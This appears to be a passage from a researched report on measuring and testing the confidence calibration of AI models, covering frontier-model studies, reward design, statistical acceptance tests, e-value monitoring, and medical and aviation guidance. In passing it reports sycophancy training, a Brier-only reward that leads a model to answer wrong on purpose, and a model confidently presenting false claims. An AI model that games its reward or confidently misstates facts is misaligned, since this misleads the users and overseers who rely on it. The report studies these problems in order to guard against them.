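The increase of 0.006 could easily be chance (p = 0.38), as Sahoo acknowledges, although the title uses the word "collapse". After a correction fitted on 200 questions, the sycophantic model had a lower ECE than the original, 0.042 against 0.060. The training may have been too weak to have much effect, since the original model tended to resist the planted answers. The test also used ordinary exam questions, so it doesn't show how confident the model would be when a user insists on something false.

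### What recent frontier models report

Sánchez ran the document test in two versions. In the easier one, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the harder one, it also held many irrelevant documents. The models reported their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the answers with a confidence of 90 or more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, which Sánchez chose because their confidence varied the least and the most, respectively.

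| Model | Folder | Answers at 90 or more | Mean confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | All documents | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | All documents | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

Fable 5 was much better calibrated here, but it was overconfident about its less certain answers. Only 65% of the 46 answers it gave with a confidence between 80 and 89 were right. There is also less evidence than the number of answers suggests, because Sánchez asked each of the 41 questions three times. With 41 independent answers, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about six points. GPT-5.6-sol's gap of 16 points is still unlikely to be due to chance, though strict grading probably inflated it.

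A harder test produced far greater overconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (August 2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then tried to prove or disprove it. They excluded eight conjectures that the model or other researchers had already settled and five with a faulty statement. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%.

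The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 10.3%, the share the model settled, would have scored 0.093. The forecasts helped to rank the conjectures. The model settled 4 of the 17 it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, some of that difference may be luck.

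Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the conjectures were selected. The list contains only those that the model rated at 50% or more, so it favours conjectures whose chances the model overestimated. Predicting whether an attempt will succeed is also different from judging a finished answer. The result is a good reason to distrust a model's forecasts about its own research, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence in ordinary answers is off by 50 points.

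Some frontier models report too little confidence. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which included spatial puzzles, arithmetic and facts that no model could know. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. An operator's settings can also affect the score. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its lowest reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest.

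On some tasks, a model's stated confidence contains no useful information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of the six, confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, or was higher when it was wrong, and no output temperature could make it useful. Average confidence differed so much between models that it was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

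### Why so many answers come with a 95

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common accounted for between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

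The accuracy figures may be too low. GPT-5.2 got only 78% on the school mathematics problems, where much weaker models do better, so the prompt or the grader may have lowered its score. That would exaggerate the overconfidence, but it wouldn't affect the bunching.

Bunching makes the ECE especially sensitive to the placement of the bin edges, because a small shift can combine or separate two large groups of answers. Dai and Wang measured this effect on GPT-5.2's answers to the general-knowledge questions.

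| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

When a model reports only a few confidence values, the tester can skip the bins and count how often the answers are right at each value.

Changing the scale helped a little. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead, GPT-5.2's average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and every model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the preference for round numbers persisted. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' stated confidence clustered near the top and became less informative. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on how the prompt asks for it, so test results from one prompt may not apply to a system that uses another.

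### Why grading rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues have argued that ordinary grading leads models to guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance. Developers who train or select models by these scores favor guessing over abstaining.

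Kalai's remedy is to choose a threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering earns 0.2 on average if p is 0.8, but loses 0.6 if p is 0.6, so in the second case the model should abstain. The hospital's payoffs from earlier have the same form. Adding 1 to each gives 1 for filing a right answer, −99 for filing a wrong one and 0 for asking the doctor, which is Kalai's rule with t = 0.99.

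This rule suits one threshold. To make a model state an honest confidence for any threshold, Damani and colleagues combined correctness with the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average for correctness alone |
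|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If the reward depends only on correctness, the stated confidence doesn't affect it. With the Brier term, the honest report of 0.60 gives the highest average reward. A model that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

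The balance between the two terms matters because, with the Brier term alone, a model can earn the highest possible reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An answer that has a 60% chance of being right and is reported with 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with only the Brier term, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

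If the Brier term has twice the weight of correctness, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose to any question it would probably miss. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this weighting cut accuracy on one dataset's hardest questions from 21% to 10%, and on its easiest from 63% to 53%. It barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but cut it to almost zero on another. With equal weights, accuracy was mostly close to that of a model trained on correctness alone.

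### How well the training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model wouldn't always have enough information to answer. The "new subjects" figures in the table are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on new subjects |
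|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the miscalibration on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On new subjects it more than halved the ECE compared with training on correctness alone, but an ECE of 0.21 is far too high for most high-stakes decisions. The second model did almost as well, so an operator who can't retrain a language model could train a separate one to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues also found that the combined reward made the model less likely to report high confidence in contradictory answers across different runs. An operator can check for these contradictions without knowing the right answer.

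*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that the training leaves much of the bunching in place. After Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with the same combined reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. They prove that the training signal for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already uses it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers had a confidence below one half.

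They therefore added ordinary fine-tuning first. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target was 0.7 for the right answers and 0.2 for the wrong ones. They then chose equal numbers of examples for every target, so that the model was trained to use the whole scale.

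| Training | ECE on mathematics | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Combined reward | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Fine-tuning, then combined reward | 0.086 | 0.182 |

The extra stage also reduced the ECE with four other kinds of reward, but the best of these results on other subjects was still about 0.17. All these trials used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show how well the training would work on a frontier model.

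### From tests to ordinary use

None of these measurements used a distribution over a model's weights, so they provide no evidence that the Bayesian methods from earlier sections help at this scale. The closest evidence in favour is Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model that they fine-tuned to choose between fixed classes. Operators who only rent access to a commercial model can't use these methods, which require the weights. Repeated sampling is not a substitute for an ensemble, because all the samples come from the same weights. The samples can agree completely on a question that other, equally plausible weights would answer differently.

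It is also unclear whether confidence that is reliable in tests is reliable in ordinary use. In the tests, the model answers one question with a checkable answer and states its confidence as a number, whereas in ordinary use it may write a page of twenty claims without stating its confidence in any of them. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the page has only a 54% chance of being free of errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard defining confidence and correctness for such text as an open problem.

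The weaker results on unfamiliar subjects are a reason for caution, and Sánchez describes one case from actual work. While helping to prepare the paper, Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed the false claims only because the account was inconsistent. Fable 5 made these errors despite being among the better calibrated models on the document test, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

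## Turning the measurements into a verdict and watching the model in use

An operator can't decide whether to accept or reject a model from a calibration score alone. Suppose the hospital rejects any network with an ECE above 0.02. Even a perfectly calibrated network would probably pass on 1,000 scans like those in the earlier example and fail on 100, because chance alone gives it a higher ECE on a smaller sample.

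A statistical test avoids this by fixing the false-rejection rate, which is the chance that a sound model fails. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that a deployment specification needs a pass or fail verdict with a controlled false-rejection rate, and divides the design of such a test into four choices:

1. The form of the prediction, such as a bell curve, a set of possible answers or a cloud of simulated outcomes.
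2. The measure of mismatch between predictions and outcomes.
3. The hypothesis, which states how much mismatch is acceptable and in which direction.
4. The testing procedure, which either examines a fixed set of cases once or follows the model while it is in use.

### Coverage tests and the probability integral transform

A coverage test counts how many outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 temperature forecasts with 95% intervals, and 90 of the outcomes fall inside. If the true coverage were 95% and the cases were independent, the count would follow a binomial distribution and have a 2.8% chance of being 90 or lower. A tester who accepts a false-rejection rate of 5% would reject the forecaster.

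The test uses only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, so it also works for conformal sets. The hospital can apply the same arithmetic to its classifier by counting how many of the answers given 99.5% confidence are correct.

For a predicted quantity, the probability integral transform (PIT) checks every level at once. It converts each outcome y into

U = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values of y or less. For a forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, an outcome of 23 gives U = 0.933. If the forecasts are calibrated, the values of U are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in simulation-based calibration, a U-shaped histogram indicates overconfidence and a hump indicates too much caution. A slope indicates forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

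Folding the values around the middle links them to coverage:

V = |2U − 1|

The outcome of 23 degrees has V = 0.866, so it lies on the edge of the central 86.6% interval. The share of cases with V below 0.95 is therefore the coverage of the 95% intervals, and the same is true at every other level.

### Why ten tests need a correction

A tester might check the coverage at ten levels, from 5% to 95%, with a false-rejection rate of 5% each. If the tests were independent, the chance that a sound model fails at least one would be

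1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

All ten tests use the same outcomes, so the real figure is lower, but Valentin notes that it stays far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. With ten tests at 0.5% each, the overall rate can't exceed 5%, however the tests are related. But the correction also makes each test weaker. The forecaster with 90 outcomes inside the 95% intervals would now pass, because rejection at the 0.5% level requires 88 or fewer.

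Valentin prefers a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the actual coverage and the stated level. For a false-rejection rate of α and N cases, a model fails if the gap exceeds

√(ln(2/α) / 2N)

With α at 5%, this limit is 13.6 percentage points for 100 forecasts and 7.1 for 365. The test makes better use of the data in the middle of the range, but it is weak at the high levels that matter most for safety. The version that tests only for overconfidence replaces the 2 in the formula with 1, which gives a limit of 6.4 points for 365 forecasts. The 95% intervals could then cover only 88.6% of outcomes and still pass. Testing 18 levels with the Bonferroni correction would reject anything below about 91.5%, and testing the 95% level alone would reject anything below about 93%. An operator whose decision depends on one level should test that level.

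Errors can cancel between groups of cases here too, so Valentin suggests sorting the cases into bins by predicted uncertainty and testing each bin. This can reveal a model that is overconfident only when its predicted uncertainty is low.

### Rejecting only overconfidence

The first of Valentin's two changes for safety is a one-sided test, which rejects a model only if its intervals contain too few outcomes. Intervals that are too wide never cause a model to fail the test.

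The one-sided test on the folded values misses only small biases in the central forecast, although Valentin describes it as effectively blind to bias. If every forecast is too low by half a standard deviation, coverage falls by at most six percentage points, which the test would usually not detect from a year of daily forecasts. If every forecast is too low by a full standard deviation, the 95% intervals contain only 83% of outcomes. The shortfall is larger at lower levels, and the model would almost certainly fail the test.

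Valentin recommends widening all of a failing model's intervals until it passes, but goes too far in saying that this is always the right direction in a safety-critical setting. A forecaster who said every day that tomorrow's temperature would be between −100 and 100 degrees would pass any one-sided test. In the hospital, a very cautious network would send every scan to the doctor, and an overloaded doctor may start to miss tumours. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, make the same point about robots that stop whenever they are unsure, and require developers to report both a robot's collision rate and how often it falls back on stopping or asking for help. The hospital should similarly limit the share of scans that the network may hand over.

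### Allowing a stated tolerance

With enough data, a tester will reject almost any model. If the true errors have a standard deviation 3% larger than the model predicts, its 95% intervals will contain 94.3% of outcomes, a difference few operators would care about. But an ordinary test of the spread would reject the model about half the time with 2,100 cases and 99% of the time with 10,000.

Valentin's second change is a tolerance, ε. The model fails only if the data show that its coverage is more than ε below the stated level. Typical values run from 0.01 to 0.05, but the right value depends on the payoffs. With a tolerance of 0.02, a network could pass while being right on only 97.5% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 99.5%. With the hospital's costs, filing those answers would mean a regret of 1.5 per scan.

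Passing such a test on a small sample is weak evidence that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain only 85% of outcomes, and the hospital tests it on 20 cases. Even with no tolerance, the model fails only if four or more outcomes fall outside their intervals, so it has about a 65% chance of passing.

Valentin calls the tolerance rule an equivalence test, but equivalence tests in medicine put the burden of proof on the other side. A company that wants approval for a copy of a drug has to show that the difference from the original is within the tolerance, so a small trial makes approval less likely. For a system that can kill people, the burden should also be on the developer. The test then also needs a known false-acceptance rate, which determines how much data the developer has to collect.

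### How many cases an extreme claim needs

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the filed answers are wrong, which is the point at which filing costs less than asking the doctor. If the error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs this to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs to test 299 cases without finding an error. For an error rate below 0.1%, the number is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the number of cases needed. Each error in the sample raises that number.

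| Errors seen | Cases needed for a rate below 1% | Cases needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The hospital has to choose its row before the test. If it starts with 299 scans and keeps adding more whenever it sees an error, the confidence is lower than 95%.

The smallest sample is also a poor choice for a good network. A network with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A larger sample with a few permitted errors gives it a better chance of passing at the same level of confidence.

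Only scans that the system would file count towards the total. If 40% of scans get a confidence above the threshold, the hospital needs about 750 scans to obtain 299 that count. Those 299 should come from different patients. To make a separate claim about blurred scans, the hospital needs another 299 that are blurred.

### Monitoring with e-values

The cases the model sees may gradually change, so the hospital should keep testing after deployment. It can't simply repeat an ordinary test every week, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Testing the accumulated data ten times at even intervals, each time at the 5% level, would raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 19%.

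An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the network's stated probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the bets are fair and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The hospital can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the same rule to test economic forecasts.

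Suppose the network gives each answer a 99.5% probability of being right, and the gambler bets that only 97% are right. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.97/0.995, or 0.975, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.03/0.005, or 6. The average factor is exactly 1 if 99.5% of the answers are right, but the money tends to grow if only 97% are. Three errors among the first 96 answers are enough to set off the alarm, since 6³ × 0.975⁹³ is just over 20. The hospital's earlier network, which was right on 97% of its scans, would set off the alarm within 96 checked answers more than half the time.

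The hospital doesn't learn whether an automatically filed answer was right, so it would have to send a random sample to a doctor to be checked. Checking one scan in 20 would add 0.05 to the average cost per scan, and about 1,900 scans would be filed by the time 96 had been checked. At an error rate of 3%, about 58 of those 1,900 would be wrong, compared with 300 in the full batch of 10,000.

The choice of bet affects what the monitor can find. With the bet on 97%, the money tends to shrink if more than 98.6% of answers are right, so an alarm may never come at 98.8%, even though filing already costs more than asking the doctor at that level. The hospital can place several bets, for example on 97%, 98% and 98.5%, and average the results. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) points out that the average is still a valid e-value, so the hospital doesn't need a Bonferroni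 correction.

A long period of good performance can also delay an alarm. After 1,000 checked answers with five errors, the money would be below one ten-millionth. If accuracy then fell to 97%, the money would take more than 600 further checks, on average, to reach the alarm level of 20. Restarting from 1 every month avoids this delay, but gives twelve chances a year of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 240 would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

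Multiplying the factors also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is made. An economist who every month predicts inflation a year ahead makes many more forecasts before learning whether the first was right. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* shows that the simple product is generally not valid in this case, and that correcting it can make the test much less likely to detect a fault.

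A falling e-value is only weak reassurance. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) explains that the forecasts may be calibrated, or the kind of miscalibration may have changed. The e-value doesn't identify the fault, so after an alarm somebody has to examine the cases that caused it.

### A weather forecaster and a lost robot

Valentin tried the tests on a simple weather model and found that the verdict depended on the test. The model predicted the next day's highest temperature from the previous 30 days. Its stated standard deviation averaged 3.2°C over one year's 365 forecasts.

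| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| PIT, errors in either direction | Fail (p = 0.001) |
| Coverage at 18 levels, overconfidence only | Fail |
| The same with a tolerance of 0.02 | Pass |
| Folded PIT, overconfidence only | Pass |
| E-value for the 90% intervals | Alarm between about day 100 and day 150 |

Valentin attributes the first failure to a bias in the central forecast, but lopsided errors, which a bell curve can't represent, are a more likely cause. The average forecast was within a tenth of a degree of the average temperature, and a bias that small could not produce such a clear failure.

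The other rows cast doubt on Valentin's view that a safety engineer could cite the folded test as evidence that the model is fit for deployment. The coverage tests found too few outcomes inside the intervals at several high levels, where the folded test is weak. The e-value also crossed 20, which still counts as an alarm even though it later fell, because the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever reaching 20. Someone who ran all five tests could get either verdict by choosing which one to report, so the operator has to choose the test before seeing the results.

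The second experiment simulated a robot that tracks its own position from noisy distance measurements, using a cloud of 500 possible positions. The robot drifted slightly in one direction, and the tracking software didn't allow for this. At each step, the monitor picked a random direction and checked whether the true position lay inside the cloud's central 90% interval along that direction. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps for each of three drift strengths.

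| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | None |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | About 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | About 143 |

Alarms came sooner and more often as the fault grew, as they should. However, 11 of the 20 runs with the strongest drift ended without an alarm. The monitor also requires the robot's true position, which is available in a simulation but often unavailable when the robot is deployed.

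### A landing system that checks its own measurements

Aircraft can't wait for the true answer either. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a system that uses the known shape of the runway instead. It estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image in four steps:

1. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. For each coordinate it gives a mean and a standard deviation, trained with log loss.
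2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's measurements.
4. It divides each discrepancy by the stated standard deviation, adds up the squares, and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

The fourth step adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. It can catch errors that the stated uncertainty misses. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position would make the corners appear where the network put them, so the discrepancies were large. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation images, the discrepancy totals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

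They trained on 10,093 images and validated on 1,261. The version they examined most closely had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel. Its calibration curve was close to the diagonal but showed slight overconfidence, and they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

A 20% error in the stated standard deviation has a larger effect towards the extremes. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the stated one and the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the misses increase as follows:

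| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Misses compared with the stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.8% | 2 times |
| 99% | 96.8% | 3 times |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 6 times |

Excess caution also weakens the fault check. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the position and orientation use up six, which leaves two to reveal a discrepancy. With two, a check designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of 12.5% if the standard deviations were too small by this amount. The correction would restore it to 5%. But if the standard deviations had been right to begin with, the same increase would lower the rate to 1.3% and hide some real faults, which makes excess caution a safety problem here as well as an inconvenience. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that standard deviations that are too large make the check less sensitive. They then say that slight underconfidence keeps it more sensitive,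 which their own calculation contradicts.

The 20% figure needs to be tested on different images, because Valentin and colleagues derived it from the validation images. They describe a random split of the images, so some of the validation runways may also appear in the training set. Using a single factor for all images may also make it too large for clear images and too small for hazy ones. Testing it in bins of predicted uncertainty would show whether this happens.

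More basically, the check can miss an error that shifts all four corners in the same way, because a slightly wrong position may fit the shifted corners perfectly and leave no discrepancy. Valentin and colleagues say that the check gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and that the system still needs validation on real-world images and in more varied conditions. The only fault they introduced was very large, so the results don't show how well the check would detect a runway end misplaced by 20 metres.

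### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published detailed, nonbinding draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The agency asks manufacturers to explain any calibration of the model's output and says that information about the output's uncertainty is important for interpreting it. For a device that gives a risk score, suitable evaluations include calibration plots and decision curve analysis, which measures the benefit of acting on the score at different thresholds.

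The FDA's advice on testing agrees closely with the statistical arguments above. It recommends that manufacturers set the criteria for success and failure in advance, justify them clinically, and control the overall false-positive rate when they run several tests. An estimate without its uncertainty is generally not acceptable as the main evidence. The analysis should account for repeated measurements of the same patient, and test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. At least three geographically diverse sites in the US may be appropriate. The FDA leaves it to manufacturers to justify how much calibration error is acceptable.

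The guidance also warns about filters that discard poor images, because some of those images may really be difficult cases. Suppose a device rejects 50 of 1,000 scans and is right on 940 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 98.9% on the scans it accepts, but would be 94% overall if it had got every rejected scan wrong. The FDA recommends reporting both the share of rejected cases and this worst-case accuracy.

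After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer should look for changes in patients, inputs and performance. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in the application for a device that resembles one already on the market, but it can make such a plan a condition of approval for some other devices. These expectations may change. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

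European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation to match the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step in making the rules. The agency is building on its existing *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, includes unfamiliar inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates in the safety assessment of a neural network. Passing a calibration test would therefore be only one part of an aviation safety case, and Valentin and colleagues say the same of their landing system.

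### A checklist for deployment

The operator should take these steps in order, since an early failure can make the later and more expensive ones unnecessary.

| Step | Finding that should stop or narrow deployment |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision, the cost of each mistake and the resulting threshold. | Stop if nobody can estimate the costs even roughly, or if nobody is available to take over the difficult cases. |
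| 2. Choose the test, tolerance, groups and sample size before seeing any results. | If there are too few independent cases to support the claim, have a person check every answer. |
| 3. Test for overconfidence at the level that the decision uses. | If the model fails, correct its probabilities and test it again on new cases before any deployment. |
| 4. Compare the cost of using the model with the cost of giving every case to a person. | Stop if the model costs more. |
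| 5. Repeat the test for each important group and each range of stated uncertainty. | Exclude any group that fails or has too few cases to test. |
| 6. Test the model under the changed conditions it is likely to meet. | Restrict it to the conditions in which it passed, and stop if the system can't recognise the others. |
| 7. If many copies will run at once, test the model's joint predictions. | If one flaw could affect every copy, start with a single copy or site. |
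| 8. Measure how often the model hands cases over, and how the staff respond to its stated confidence. | Stop if the staff can't keep up, or if they accept too many confident mistakes. |
| 9. Check a random sample of answers in use and monitor them with e-values. | After an alarm, return to manual checking until somebody finds the cause. If nobody can learn the right answers, don't let the model act alone. |
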